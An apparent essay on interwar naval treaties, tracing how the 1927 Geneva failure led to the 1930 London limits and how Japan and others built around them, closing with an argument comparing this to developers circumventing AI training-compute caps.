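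The Admiralty had worked out its rivals' allowances by the same method as its own. The United States would have 47 cruisers, 25 for the battle fleet and 22 to protect trade. Japan would have 21, 12 fewer than it already had, with 15 for the fleet and 6 for trade.

The Americans objected to small cruisers with 6-inch guns because the ships lacked the range to operate far from a base, and because Britain could arm more than forty fast merchant steamers with guns of the same size. An American cruiser with 8-inch guns could easily defeat an armed steamer, but one with 6-inch guns might not. Time quotes Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, complaining that the British plan would give his country "a kitten fleet".

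Britain maintained that its need for cruisers to protect its trade did not depend on other navies. Gibson replied that all naval needs were relative. To test the British claim, he proposed giving Britain most of the small cruisers it wanted and the United States a slight lead in large ones. William Bridgeman, the head of the British delegation, answered that Britain would match the American large cruisers ship for ship.

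That answer was consistent, since the Admiralty claimed an absolute need only for trade cruisers. But British ministers soon found that they could not consider the two types separately. If the United States built 70 cruisers, Japan would ask for about 50, and the Admiralty would then need more than 70. Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, called this a vicious circle. Gibson was largely right, even about trade cruisers, because a ship on a trade route might have to fight a Japanese cruiser.

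The British cabinet disagreed over whether to accept parity with the United States. Churchill wrote that there could be no real parity between a country whose navy was its life and one whose navy was for prestige. British cruisers would be spread around the world, while the United States could concentrate an equal number in one place. Lord Cecil, the second British delegate, thought it foolish to object, because the Americans could afford to build as many ships as they liked whether or not Britain agreed. Bridgeman publicly accepted the principle of parity at the end of June, and Churchill and Beatty spent much of July trying to limit what he had conceded.

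### Where the conference broke down

On 5 July the Americans raised their offer to 400,000 tons each for Britain and the United States. They wanted to use 250,000 tons for 25 large cruisers and to be free to put 8-inch guns on the rest.

The Admiralty could not get the fleet it wanted from this total. If Britain built fifteen large cruisers, the other 55 could average only about 4,500 tons. If it matched the Americans with 25 large cruisers, the other 45 could average only about 3,300 tons, and they might meet American ships of the same class armed with 8-inch guns.

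By 17 July the British and Japanese had agreed that Britain could have 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, and Japan 325,000. Britain and the United States would have twelve 10,000-ton cruisers each and Japan eight. Each navy could also keep certain existing ships, including Japan's four smaller 8-inch cruisers and Britain's York. Until the end of 1936, new cruisers outside the 10,000-ton class could not exceed 6,000 tons or carry guns above 6 inches.

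The Admiralty disliked the plan, and the government called Bridgeman and Cecil home. Beatty warned that even a temporary agreement on equal numbers of small cruisers would become a precedent. On 26 July the cabinet approved a revised plan totalling 590,000 tons, which now included submarines. The ministers split ten to six over the guns. The majority insisted on a 6-inch limit for small cruisers until 1936. The minority, which included Bridgeman and Cecil, wanted permission to accept 8-inch guns as a last resort, in an agreement lasting only until 1931.

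When Bridgeman presented the revised plan on 28 July, Gibson said he had no authority to sign a treaty that limited new cruisers to guns smaller than 8 inches. The next day the British cabinet again refused to concede, rejecting Cecil's idea of a short treaty that allowed 8-inch guns. Beatty objected to a compromise gun of about 7 inches because a new type would be inconvenient and mean heavier, more expensive ships.

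Japan made the last attempt on 2 August, proposing that Britain and Japan complete only the programmes they had already approved and that the United States promise not to build beyond British strength. The limits of twelve, twelve and eight large cruisers would stand, small cruisers could be up to 8,000 tons, and the powers would meet again by early 1931. The British cabinet was ready to accept an amended version. But on the evening of 3 August the Americans insisted that Britain also accept a ceiling of 400,000 tons on its cruisers, and the British delegates refused. The next morning the Americans turned down a treaty covering only large cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the conference ended that afternoon.

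The conference therefore failed over small cruisers' guns in the British plan and Britain's total tonnage in the Japanese plan. Time's *Limitations Deadlock* had reported in July that the British and Americans agreed on 450,000 tons of cruisers and disagreed only about how to divide it. Any such agreement did not last, since the final dispute was over 400,000 tons. The gun and tonnage issues were also connected, because a low total with free choice of guns suited a navy that wanted fewer, larger ships, while a high total with small guns suited one that wanted many ships.

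### The American cruiser act of 1929

In February 1927 Ronald Campbell of the British Foreign Office had written that Coolidge's administration probably did not want a large building programme, but that "if no agreement is reached, the case for building is unassailable". As the talks collapsed, however, Beatty told the cabinet that their failure would not lead to a naval race with the United States, and that if it did, Britain had enough of a lead in cruisers to wait.

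Campbell's prediction was more accurate. In February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more 10,000-ton cruisers and an aircraft carrier. The navy was to begin five cruisers in each of three financial years, though the president could suspend the work if the powers reached a naval agreement. This brought the American programme to 23 ships, compared with Britain's fifteen.

The navy had begun only two of the fifteen authorised ships by April 1930. Even so, the act weakened Churchill's argument that the American public would refuse to pay for a large cruiser fleet. It also let American negotiators offer to give up ships that Congress had approved in exchange for concessions.

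### Hoover, MacDonald and fifty cruisers

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald formed a Labour government in Britain in June. Both wanted an agreement, and this time their governments negotiated before calling a conference. By late July they had agreed on equal fighting strength in each category, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)*. Hoover held back three cruisers of the 1929 programme, as Papers Past's *Naval Armaments* reported.

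The largest change was in Britain's requirement, which MacDonald's government reduced from 70 cruisers to 50. The Admiralty accepted this for the years up to 1936. The concession was smaller than it looks, because Britain's building programme was already too small to maintain 70 cruisers, and Labour was cutting it further.

*The Spectator* noted in October that the United States had also made a concession, admitting that Britain's many trade routes justified a large cruiser total. In return, Britain accepted that the United States could have a few more of the largest ships. The Spectator's *The Formula of Parity* (1929) called this kind of parity a fiction but said this did not matter. Statesmen had taken control of the negotiations from naval experts, and the magazine considered exact strengths less important if countries kept the Kellogg Pact, the 1928 treaty in which they renounced war.

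Senator Borah, who had campaigned for the Washington conference, was less satisfied. In Papers Past's *Naval Limitations*, he says parity would mean a great deal if the two navies also made reductions, but very little if they only agreed on limits. He put Britain's modern cruisers at 59, with eight more on the way. To match a fleet of that size, the United States would have had to build many more cruisers.

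### The yardstick

Hoover hoped to solve the problem of unlike cruisers with a formula that he called a yardstick. The idea was older, since Braisted writes that Hughes had asked the General Board for a yardstick in 1921. Gibson proposed Hoover's version in April 1929 at disarmament talks run by the League of Nations. He suggested adjusting a ship's tonnage for its age, its size and the calibre of its guns. In its simplest form, the calculation would be:

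*Equivalent tons = actual tons × age factor × size factor × gun factor*

A new 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns might count at its full tonnage, while an older or more lightly armed ship would count for less. Two navies would be equal if their equivalent tonnages matched, even if one had many more ships.

Hoover's government did not publish the factors, so its calculations cannot be reproduced. Papers Past's *Reduction of Sea Power*, a cable from August 1929, says that the Americans expected to give a low value to cruisers meant mainly for policing the seas, and to use the yardstick only for cruisers and aircraft carriers. Charles Dawes, the American ambassador in London, doubted that a joint commission of naval experts could agree on a yardstick. Papers Past's *Dawes’ Naval “Yardstick”* reported his suggestion that each government should first work separately.

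By September the two governments were close to agreement. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, wrote that their experts differed only over whether three of the American cruisers should be 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns, according to the US State Department. In November Dawes called the remaining gap a minor matter of 30,000 tons out of 2,400,000, as reported in the Hawera Star's *Naval Parity* (1929). The gap was about 1 per cent of the total he used, but it amounted to three 10,000-ton cruisers, equivalent to a fifth of Britain's force of 8-inch ships.

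According to a cable on Papers Past, Stimson proposed at the London conference in February 1930 that the United States have eighteen large cruisers and Britain fifteen, and that Britain get 42,000 more tons of small cruisers in compensation. If the three extra American ships totaled 30,000 tons, Britain would have received 1.4 tons of small cruisers for each extra American ton of large ones. The final treaty gave the United States 33,200 more tons of large cruisers and Britain 48,700 more tons of small ones, a ratio of about 1.5.

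The treaty also contains an explicit exchange rate. For each of its last three large cruisers, the United States could instead build 15,166 tons of small ones. The negotiators seem to have chosen this rate so that the United States could match British tonnage when each country had fifteen large cruisers, rather than deriving it from the yardstick. With all three exchanges, the United States would have 150,000 tons of large cruisers and 188,998 tons of small ones, a total of 338,998 tons, against Britain's 339,000. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how the negotiators rated an 8-inch cruiser in battle.

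### The terms of the London treaty

The five powers signed the treaty on 22 April 1930. The text on NavWeaps divides cruisers at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches (155 millimetres), the calibre of France's smaller cruiser guns. Ships with larger guns became known as heavy cruisers and the others as light cruisers.

| Category | United States (tons) | British Commonwealth (tons) | Japan (tons) | Japan as a share of the US figure |
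|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Maximum number of heavy cruisers | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 70% |

Britain's light-cruiser tonnage was enough for 35 ships averaging about 5,500 tons, which brought its fleet to 50 cruisers when added to its 15 heavy ones. Its total cruiser tonnage was 61,000 tons below the 400,000-ton limit it had refused at Geneva. The United States accepted 18 heavy cruisers after asking for 25, and agreed to a separate class for ships with smaller guns. Japan received 70 per cent of the American tonnage overall, as it had wanted, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers.

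The treaty softened this last term by delaying some of the American ships. The United States planned to complete fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935. It could not begin the sixteenth before 1933 or complete it before 1936, and the dates for the seventeenth and eighteenth were one and two years later. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, so while it lasted Japan would have twelve ships against at most sixteen completed American ones. Japan's tonnage was about 72 per cent of that of the first fifteen American ships.

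The totals applied to ships completed by 31 December 1936, when the treaty ended. To prevent overbuilding before then, the powers agreed that a navy could lay down new ships only to reach its total or to replace ships close to the age limit. Notes exchanged in May and June 1930 confirmed that it could replace heavy cruisers only with heavy cruisers and light cruisers only with light cruisers. Navies could, however, transfer tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the receiving category.

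The powers also closed the gap that had allowed Japan to begin Ryujo outside the carrier total. They defined a carrier as any surface warship, "whatever its displacement", designed specifically and exclusively to carry aircraft that could take off from it and land on it. A cruiser with a flight deck still counted as a cruiser, but a navy could fit such decks to no more than a quarter of its cruiser tonnage.

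Destroyers could not exceed 1,850 tons or carry guns above 5.1 inches, and no more than 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage could be in ships above 1,500 tons. Submarines were now usually limited to 2,000 tons and 5.1-inch guns. Each power could have three larger ones of up to 2,800 tons, and a clause let France keep Surcouf, a submarine of 2,880 tons with 8-inch guns.

Some ships remained outside every total. A surface warship of 600 tons or less was exempt whatever its speed or weapons. One of between 600 and 2,000 tons was exempt if it met all of these conditions:

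- It had no gun above 6.1 inches.
- It had no more than four guns above 3 inches.
- It could not launch torpedoes.
- Its designed speed was no more than 20 knots.

Supply ships, transports and other vessels not built to fight were exempt at any size if they met further conditions, including having no armour and no minelaying equipment. The powers also listed existing minelayers, old cruisers and other special vessels that they could keep outside the totals. Japan's list came to 61,430 tons and included five old cruisers that it would eventually have to give up.

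France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept the totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which bound only the other three powers. Those three could not be sure what France and Italy would build, so they added a safeguard clause that let them exceed their own totals in response.

Fanning (1994) argues in *Peace and Disarmament* that the failure at Geneva, which he attributes partly to each country's politics, helped prepare the way for London. Some of the London treaty's terms support his argument. The 16 per cent limit on large destroyers, the 1,850-ton ceiling and the thirteen-year life of a submarine had all appeared in Britain's proposal of 28 July 1927. Navies had settled much of the detail at Geneva, and in 1930 their governments were willing to compromise on the numbers.

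### What the treaty stopped

The heavy-cruiser limits mostly matched what navies already had. Japan's eight large ships and four smaller ones came to exactly its limit of 108,400 tons at their declared weights. Britain's fifteen also filled its quota, excluding the old Hawkins class, which it was to dispose of. The United States had ten and could build eight more, five fewer than Congress had approved.

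The table gives the number of cruisers with guns of about 8 inches that each navy began before the London treaty and during it.

| Navy | Begun, February 1922 to April 1930 | London limit | Begun, April 1930 to the end of 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| British Empire | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Japan | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| France | 6 | None | 1 |
| Italy | 5 | None | 2 |
| Total | 48 | | 11 |

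Heavy-cruiser building fell from about six ships a year to fewer than two after the London treaty. The treaty can't explain the whole drop, because building also fell in France and Italy, which had no total limit. Together they began heavy cruisers at about a third of their earlier rate, compared with about a quarter for the three countries with limits. Britain had also cancelled its last two heavy cruisers before it signed. This suggests that money and changing naval needs would have slowed building anyway, though the numbers are small, and France and Italy may have built less partly because the larger navies had stopped.

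The treaty's effect is clearest in the United States. The navy began its last three heavy cruisers in 1933, 1934 and 1935, each in the first year the treaty allowed, and stopped at eighteen. It had legal authority to build 23, so the limit probably prevented some or all of the other five, though Congress might not have paid for them during the Depression. Without a treaty, Japan would also have had a reason to build more, because 70 per cent of 23 American heavy cruisers would have been sixteen, four more than it had.

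An agreement at Geneva would have set a lower limit on 8-inch-gun cruisers than the London treaty did. The plan of July 1927 would have allowed twelve for the United States, thirteen for Britain and twelve for Japan, a total of 37, including the smaller 8-inch ships that navies could have kept. The London treaty allowed 45, with six of the eight extra ships going to the United States and two to Britain. The three-year delay therefore made the cap less strict, mainly because the United States had decided to build in the meantime.

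In March 1930, according to The Harvard Crimson, Stimson had to answer petitions from Americans who feared that the conference would enlarge the world's navies. They had a point about American cruisers, since the United States had about 170,000 tons of modern cruisers built or under construction and the treaty allowed it 323,500, more than the top of the range it had proposed at Geneva. Andrade writes in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* that the London treaty worried American naval strategists, but that they adapted to treaty limits more easily than to neglect by Congress. An allowance well above the existing fleet gave the navy a target to cite when it asked Congress for money.

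The treaty made real cuts elsewhere. The five powers extended the pause in replacing battleships until the end of 1936, except for ships that France and Italy had already been entitled to start. The United States agreed to take three battleships out of service, Britain five capital ships and Japan one, though each could keep one as a partly disarmed training ship. The destroyer limit allowed the United States to keep about 130 of its wartime ships, roughly half of those it still had, though most were nearing the end of their official life.

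The London treaty set no separate maximum size for light cruisers, although Britain had wanted to limit them to 7,500 tons and later to 6,000. A navy that had used up its heavy-cruiser allowance could still build a 10,000-ton cruiser if the ship's guns were no larger than 6.1 inches and its tonnage fitted within the navy's light-cruiser total.

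## What navies built around the 1930 limits

After 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan each had a total limit on every main type of warship, so none could get around a cap on one type simply by building more of another, as all three could in the 1920s. They could still use the 1930 treaty's dividing lines between types and the ships it exempted. Japan, which had the lowest totals of the three, did this the most.

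### Large light cruisers

By April 1930 Japan had begun all twelve heavy cruisers the treaty allowed. In October 1931 it laid down Mogami, the first of four ships that counted as light cruisers because their guns were exactly 6.1 inches. Each had fifteen of these guns in five triple turrets, a 4-inch armour belt and a speed of 37 knots. Japan declared each ship at 8,500 tons.

In the 1920s a cruiser's declared weight hardly mattered as long as it was no more than 10,000 tons. Under the 1930 limits, every ton of light cruiser counted against Japan's allowance of 100,450. Japan planned six Mogami-type ships with a declared weight of 8,500 tons each, or 51,000 tons in total, about half the allowance. The finished ships weighed about 11,000 tons each, so some 15,000 tons went uncounted. At least 1,000 tons of the excess on each ship was deliberate, because the designers were actually aiming for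 9,500. When British intelligence reported the declared weight in 1935, the Admiralty's chief designer is said to have replied that the Japanese must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying.

While the London treaty was in force, the designers had also made it possible to change the guns later. The treaty had expired by 1939, so the navy did not break it when it began replacing each triple turret with a twin 8-inch one. If shell weight rises with the cube of the calibre, ten 8-inch shells weigh about 50% more than fifteen 6.1-inch ones. The last two of the six ships, Tone and Chikuma, received 8-inch guns while still under construction. Japan therefore had eighteen heavy cruisers by 1940, the number that the treaty had allowed the United States.

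Britain and the United States answered the Mogamis with large light cruisers of their own.

| Class | Navy | Begun | Ships | Standard tons | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mogami | Japan | 1931 to 1934 | 4 | 8,500 declared, about 11,000 actual | 15 of 6.1 inches |
| Town | Britain | 1934 to 1936 | 10 | 9,100 to about 10,000 | 12 of 6 inches |
| Brooklyn | United States | 1935 to 1936 | 9 | About 10,000 | 15 of 6 inches |

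Hilary Jones had valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch one. By that measure, a Brooklyn's battery was worth about fourteen 8-inch guns, more than any treaty cruiser carried. Japan's decision to rearm the Mogamis with 8-inch guns suggests that its officers disagreed.

The Mogamis led Britain to build larger cruisers, much as Japan's 8-inch cruisers had in 1923. The Admiralty had been building light cruisers of about 7,000 tons, and then the Arethusa class of about 5,200 tons with six guns, to have as many ships as possible. It moved to the Town class because it did not want its cruisers outclassed. This time, however, larger ships meant fewer ships, because they all counted against a limit on total tonnage. The ten Towns used enough tonnage for about eighteen Arethusas.

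The total also limited how many Brooklyns the United States could build. The ten light cruisers it already had took up about 70,500 of its 143,500 tons, which left room for seven ships of 10,000 tons. It built seven, then began two more in December 1936 to replace older ships.

The three navies began 25 large light cruisers, counting Tone and Chikuma, between April 1930 and the end of 1936. The United States also began eight heavy cruisers. That makes about 4.9 large cruisers a year, compared with 4.5 cruisers with 8-inch guns a year between the Washington and London treaties. The London treaty therefore did not slow the three navies' building of large cruisers. It did limit their total cruiser tonnage, apart from the weight that Japan concealed.

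### Small torpedo boats and gunboats

Surface warships of 600 tons or less did not count toward any tonnage total, whatever their weapons. According to *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, an entry in Japan's Failure Knowledge Database of engineering accidents, Japan's 1931 programme called for destroyers of 1,400 and 1,000 tons. The navy cancelled the 1,000-ton type because of the limit on total destroyer tonnage. It then designed the Chidori-class torpedo boat to do the same work in coastal waters while staying under 600 tons.

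This is better evidence of diversion than any of the cruisers of the 1920s, because the navy replaced a ship that counted toward the limits with one that did not. The scale was small, though. Japan planned twenty of the boats and completed four. At 600 tons each, all twenty would have added 12,000 tons, or 11 per cent of its destroyer total.

Histories often list French and Italian torpedo boats of about the same size as further ways around the treaty.

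| Class | Navy | Ships | Guns | Torpedo tubes | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chidori | Japan | 4 | Three 5-inch | Four 21-inch | 30 |
| La Melpomène | France | 12 | Two 3.9-inch | Two 21.7-inch | 34 |
| Spica | Italy | 30 | Three 3.9-inch | Four 17.7-inch | 34 |

The exemption mattered much less to France and Italy because they had no destroyer totals, so a slightly heavier boat would not have counted against a limit either. They may have stayed near 600 tons in case a later agreement gave them totals, a possibility that the treaty text on NavWeaps leaves open. But small torpedo boats were also cheap and suited to the Mediterranean and the Channel, so they are weak evidence that the treaty diverted construction into exempt ships.

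Japan tried to fit much more armament within the weight limit. Navypedia puts the Chidoris' weapons at 22.7 per cent of their displacement and describes the boats as far better armed than their French and Italian counterparts. Britain used the exemption to build the Kingfisher class, coastal escorts of about 500 tons that carried a single 4-inch gun and no torpedoes and could not substitute for destroyers.

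The treaty also exempted slow warships of up to 2,000 tons that carried no torpedoes. The United States built two gunboats, Erie and Charleston, to the limits of this exemption, with four 6-inch guns, a speed of 20 knots and a weight of 2,000 tons. They had the guns of a small cruiser but could not keep up with a fleet, and the navy built no more.

### Tenders that could become carriers

Now that small carriers counted toward the limits, Japan had about 11,800 tons of its carrier total left after Akagi, Kaga, Hosho and Ryujo, enough for one more small ship. But the treaty exempted tenders, which carry fuel, spare parts and supplies for other vessels, if they met conditions that included a top speed of no more than 20 knots and no equipment for landing aircraft. Designers could meet these conditions and still plan a hull that could take a flight deck later.

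In April 1933 Japan laid down the submarine tender Taigei with conversion to an aircraft carrier in mind. The navy took the ship out of service in December 1941, gave it new engines and a flight deck, and recommissioned it as the carrier Ryuho in November 1942. It could then make 26.5 knots and carry 31 aircraft, or a few more if crowded. Two similar tenders, begun in 1934 and 1935, became the carriers Shoho and Zuiho, and the seaplane tenders Chitose and Chiyoda became carriers later in the war.

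The five ships came to about 50,000 tons as tenders, more than 60 per cent of Japan's carrier allowance. The first to become a carrier was Zuiho, in December 1940, four years after the totals expired. The tenders gave Japan no extra carriers under the treaty, but they let it add carriers more quickly afterwards.

### Land-based aircraft

Hughes had left naval aircraft out of his plan in 1921, and no later naval treaty limited the number a navy could fly from land. During the 1930s the Japanese navy developed twin-engined bombers that could fly from island bases and attack an American fleet far out in the Pacific. In December 1941 such bombers sank the British battleship Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse off Malaya.

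Japan probably built some of these aircraft because the London treaty limited its ships. Japanese officers asked for more aircraft partly to make up for the ships they had given up at London, and the government paid for new naval air groups alongside the Mogami-class cruisers. But Japan would have had good reason to build these aircraft even without the limits. Aircraft were improving quickly, and air forces that no naval treaty affected were also buying long-range bombers.

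### Tomozuru

Japan's small warships were dangerously top-heavy. When a ship leans over, its buoyancy pushes up on the lower side and its weight pulls down through the centre of gravity, which turns the ship upright again. For small angles, the leverage is:

*Righting lever ≈ metacentric height × sine of the angle of lean*

A ship's metacentric height is the distance from its centre of gravity up to a point that depends on the shape and depth of the hull. Raising the centre of gravity by 30 centimetres reduces this distance by the same amount, which is a lot for a small warship because its metacentric height is usually less than a metre.

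A weight limit tends to raise a ship's centre of gravity if the navy will not give up any weapons. Designers then have to save weight on the hull and engines, which are lower in the ship than the guns, torpedo tubes and bridge.

When the builders weighed Chidori after its launch in April 1933, they found it 30 tons too heavy, with its centre of gravity 30 centimetres higher than planned. On trials at 28 knots, a moderate turn of the rudder made the boat roll more than 30 degrees. The navy widened the hull with bulges along the sides, tested the boat again and accepted it.

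Tomozuru, the third of the class, entered service on 24 February 1934. On 12 March, while returning to Sasebo from a night exercise in rough weather, it capsized, killing 100 men. Failure Knowledge Database explains that the boat had a full load of torpedoes but was short of the fuel and water that would have lowered its centre of gravity. The waves came from behind and to one side, at close to the boat's natural rate of rolling. Searchers found the hull still afloat, and rescuers gave the men trapped inside air and liquid food while towing it to port.

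An inquiry under Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo blamed the capsizing on insufficient stability. *A Consideration on the Capsizing Accident of Torpedo Boat Tomozuru* (Kojima, 2021) notes that later writers seldom looked further into the cause, and reconstructs the hull's shape from surviving drawings to investigate it. The navy had believed that its ships could not capsize, and after the inquiry's finding it had to check all of them.

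Japan's six Hatsuharu-class destroyers were among the worst ships built around the limits. The treaty allowed only 16 per cent of Japan's destroyer tonnage, just under 17,000 tons, to be in ships above 1,500 tons. Its 24 Fubukis already came to about 42,000 tons, so any new destroyer could not exceed 1,500 tons. The navy wanted a 1,400-ton ship with almost the same weapons as the 1,750-ton Fubukis. The designers fitted five 5-inch guns instead of six and kept all nine torpedo tubes. On trials, Hatsuharu leaned 38 degrees in a gentle turn.

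| Class | Changes after the inquiry |
|---|---|
| Chidori | 5-inch guns replaced by 4.7-inch ones; two of four torpedo tubes removed; 60 to 90 tons of ballast added; speed cut from 30 to 28 knots and range from 3,000 to 1,600 nautical miles |
| Hatsuharu | Three of nine torpedo tubes removed; bridge lowered by one level; about 70 tons of ballast added |

The Hatsuharus' designers had used welding and lighter frames to save about 65 tons of hull weight compared with a Fubuki, but the ballast cancelled the whole saving.

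Japan cancelled the other sixteen Chidoris and built eight torpedo boats of the Otori class instead. These had three 4.7-inch guns and three torpedo tubes, fewer weapons than the original Chidoris, but weighed 840 tons. That was 40 per cent above the limit for exemption, so the boats that Japan finished before the treaty expired should have counted as destroyers.

### The typhoon of September 1935

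On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet, which the Japanese navy had assembled for its annual manoeuvres, met a typhoon about 250 miles off the north-east coast of Honshu. Waves broke the bows off two Fubuki-class destroyers, Hatsuyuki and Yugiri, and more than fifty men died. All the ships in the storm suffered some damage. The plates of Mogami's welded bow buckled, and Taigei leaned more than 50 degrees and temporarily went out of control.

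*Fierce Typhoon* (Auckland Star, 1935), a cable from Tokyo, attributed the losses to a collision between four destroyers and an aircraft carrier. Its toll of one man killed and 54 swept overboard is roughly right, but the collision story was probably a cover. Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* mentions no collision and says the authorities strictly concealed what had happened.

Designers at the time calculated a hull's strength by assuming waves twenty times as long as they were high. In the typhoon, the cruiser Nachi recorded waves 100 to 150 metres long and 10 to 15 metres high, a ratio of about ten. Kobayashi explains that changing the ratio from twenty to ten raised the stress on a Fubuki by 45 per cent amidships and 69 per cent near the bow. To save weight, the designers had used relatively thin reinforcement at the ends of the hull, and the finished ships were heavier than planned.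 The bow plates buckled repeatedly until they cracked.

The navy had received a warning in July, when the destroyer Murakumo came back from a fast run in heavy seas with wrinkled plates. An officer who examined the ship reported that the class was too weak and recommended that the navy reconsider sending it on the manoeuvres. His superior rejected the report for fear of embarrassment, and the navy strengthened only Murakumo.

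Kobayashi blames the naval treaties for the weak hulls, arguing that they led Japan to want more fighting power from each ship. The treaties can only have affected the two destroyers that broke up indirectly, because Japan designed the Fubukis in the 1920s, when it could have made the hulls heavier without breaking any rule. The battleship ratio may have made the navy more eager for powerful destroyers, but the unrealistic assumption about waves was a separate error.

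The treaty limits are easier to blame for Mogami's structural weakness, since Japan was trying to fit a heavy cruiser's fighting power into a much lower declared tonnage. Gunnery trials had cracked the ship's welds before the typhoon. The navy later strengthened the hulls and added bulges to the sides, which slowed the class by about two knots.

Repairs to the fleet continued until the end of 1938. On many small ships, workers stripped off most of the plating and decks and replaced welds with rivets at joints critical to the hull's strength. The Fubukis came out roughly 300 tons heavier and several knots slower. The repairs added back much of the weight that Japan's designers had saved, and Japan paid to rebuild many ships it had already paid to build.

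### Less room than in the 1920s

The table compares what Britain, the United States and Japan built outside any total limit before and after the London treaty. The post-treaty figures include the weight that Japan left out of its declarations.

| Period | Ships or weight outside the totals | Tons |
|---|---|---|
| February 1922 to April 1930 | 37 cruisers with 8-inch guns | 355,000 |
| April 1930 to the end of 1936 | Five Japanese tenders | About 50,000 |
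| | Excess weight of six Japanese light cruisers | About 15,000 |
| | Twelve Japanese torpedo boats | About 9,000 |
| | Two American gunboats | 4,000 |

The later total is about 78,000 tons, or a little under 12,000 tons a year, compared with 43,000 a year in the 1920s. Nearly two-thirds of it was in tenders that could not operate as carriers until the navy rebuilt them. The second round of limits therefore left much less room to build around them than the first did, at least for ships.

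The comparison has some weaknesses. The earlier figure leaves out destroyers and submarines, which also had no limits on total tonnage in the 1920s, so it understates how much building the London treaty restricted. The later figure leaves out aircraft and British escorts. The Depression also held back building in the early 1930s, although Japan would probably have completed more than four Chidoris if the design had been safe. In 1936 Britain used the treaty's safeguard clause to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

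In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of a new conference in London after the other powers refused it equality. That March, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty that limited new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns, so none of them could begin another Town- or Brooklyn-class cruiser. Without Japan, they did not agree on any totals. The Washington treaty and the 1930 totals expired on 31 December 1936, and from then on no treaty limited how many warships Britain, the United States or Japan could build.

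## The argument from cruisers to algorithms

AI companies train large models by running enormous numbers of simple calculations on specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of these calculations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute cap forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP, or clusters of chips above a set size. Developers might get round such a cap through algorithmic progress, which means improving their methods so that a given level of capability takes less compute. Navies likewise kept gaining strength after 1922 in ways that the battleship cap did not cover.

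### Caps and triggers

A law can use a compute threshold to trigger closer scrutiny instead of capping training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, but may still train and sell it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Heim, 2024) recommends using a threshold this way, partly because better methods could greatly reduce the compute an advanced model needs. The Washington treaty similarly required each power to tell the others when it laid down a replacement capital ship.

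*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI and separates strict thresholds, which prohibit training, from those that only require a licence or monitoring. Four of the proposals specify numerical thresholds, with strict limits between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Two of these proposals require supervision from 10^25 FLOP and ban training from 10^27.

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a dangerous model. If that amount falls below the trigger, regulators may not hear about the model in time, and if it falls below the cap, anyone may lawfully train it.

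A cap on each training run resembles the treaty's per-ship limit because a developer could do any number of runs just below it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, also considers a monthly budget of perhaps 10^21 FLOP for each developer, which is closer to a total limit. Navies built most of their cruisers up to the per-ship limit in the 1920s, and developers would probably do the same with training runs.

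### The argument in five steps

None of the writers discussed here makes the whole argument from cruisers to algorithms. The version below is a reconstruction from claims they make separately.

1. A compute cap limits one input to AI capability, not capability itself.
2. Rival companies and governments still want more capable AI.
3. They have other ways to get it that the cap does not count.
4. The cap pushes effort into those other ways, or they improve anyway.
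5. The gains are large and fast enough to make up for the compute that the cap denies.

If all five claims are true, a cap on training compute alone delays dangerous AI but does not stop it.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, comes closest to this argument, though he reasons from AI research rather than naval history. He expects better methods and new ways of using compute to make a training cap less effective over time. Governments that wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months would therefore probably have to restrict some research as well.

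### Testing the claims on the naval record

Tonnage, like training compute, was an input. The French cruisers Suffren and Algérie both nominally weighed 10,000 tons, but Algérie carried almost three times as much armour. Governments limited tonnage because they could define it in advance, and the case for limiting compute is similar. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, explains that a limit on capability would be better, but that nobody can confidently predict before training what a new AI will be able to do.

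*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats training compute as only a high-level proxy for what a model can do, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between compute and performance on standard tests. Both can be right, because the compute needed for any particular score can fall each year even if compute and performance are strongly correlated across models. Newer models have also tended to combine more compute with better methods, so some of the improvement attributed to compute may be due to the methods.

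The naval record only partly supports the claim that rivals still want what a cap denies them. Japan looked for ways to offset its 60 per cent ratio in battleships, but Britain repeatedly cut its cruiser programme to save money before any treaty required it. If a government accepted a compute cap because it feared AI, it would have little reason to look for ways around the cap unless it suspected that others were doing so.

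Companies have a stronger motive than the shipyards had, because they can sell more capable AI to customers worldwide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the United States and China. He considers capital spending of up to $9 trillion over five years.

The 1922 treaty left navies free to compete in other weapons, including cruisers and aircraft. A cap on training does not limit the compute a developer uses for inference, which means running a finished model. Reasoning models, for example, get better results by working longer on each problem. If the rule limits only the size of a cluster, a developer could also split one large training run across several smaller, legal clusters.

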